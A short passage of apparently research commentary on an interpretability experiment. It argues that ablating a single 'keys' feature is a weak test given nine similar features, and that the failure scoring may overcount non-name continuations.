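The intervention doesn't rule out that the word's representation causes the failures. The next nine features had almost equally large differences, with d between 2.66 and 2.90. If several of them also respond to "keys", removing one would leave the rest in place, as in the backup network. Removing them together would be a stronger test.

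The failures may also come from the scoring, which counts any word other than the right name as a failure, even if it isn't a name. After "gave the keys to", a model might well continue with "the car", so it could fail on nearly every such prompt without confusing the two people. Comparing the logits of the two names would show whether the model still ranks the right one higher.
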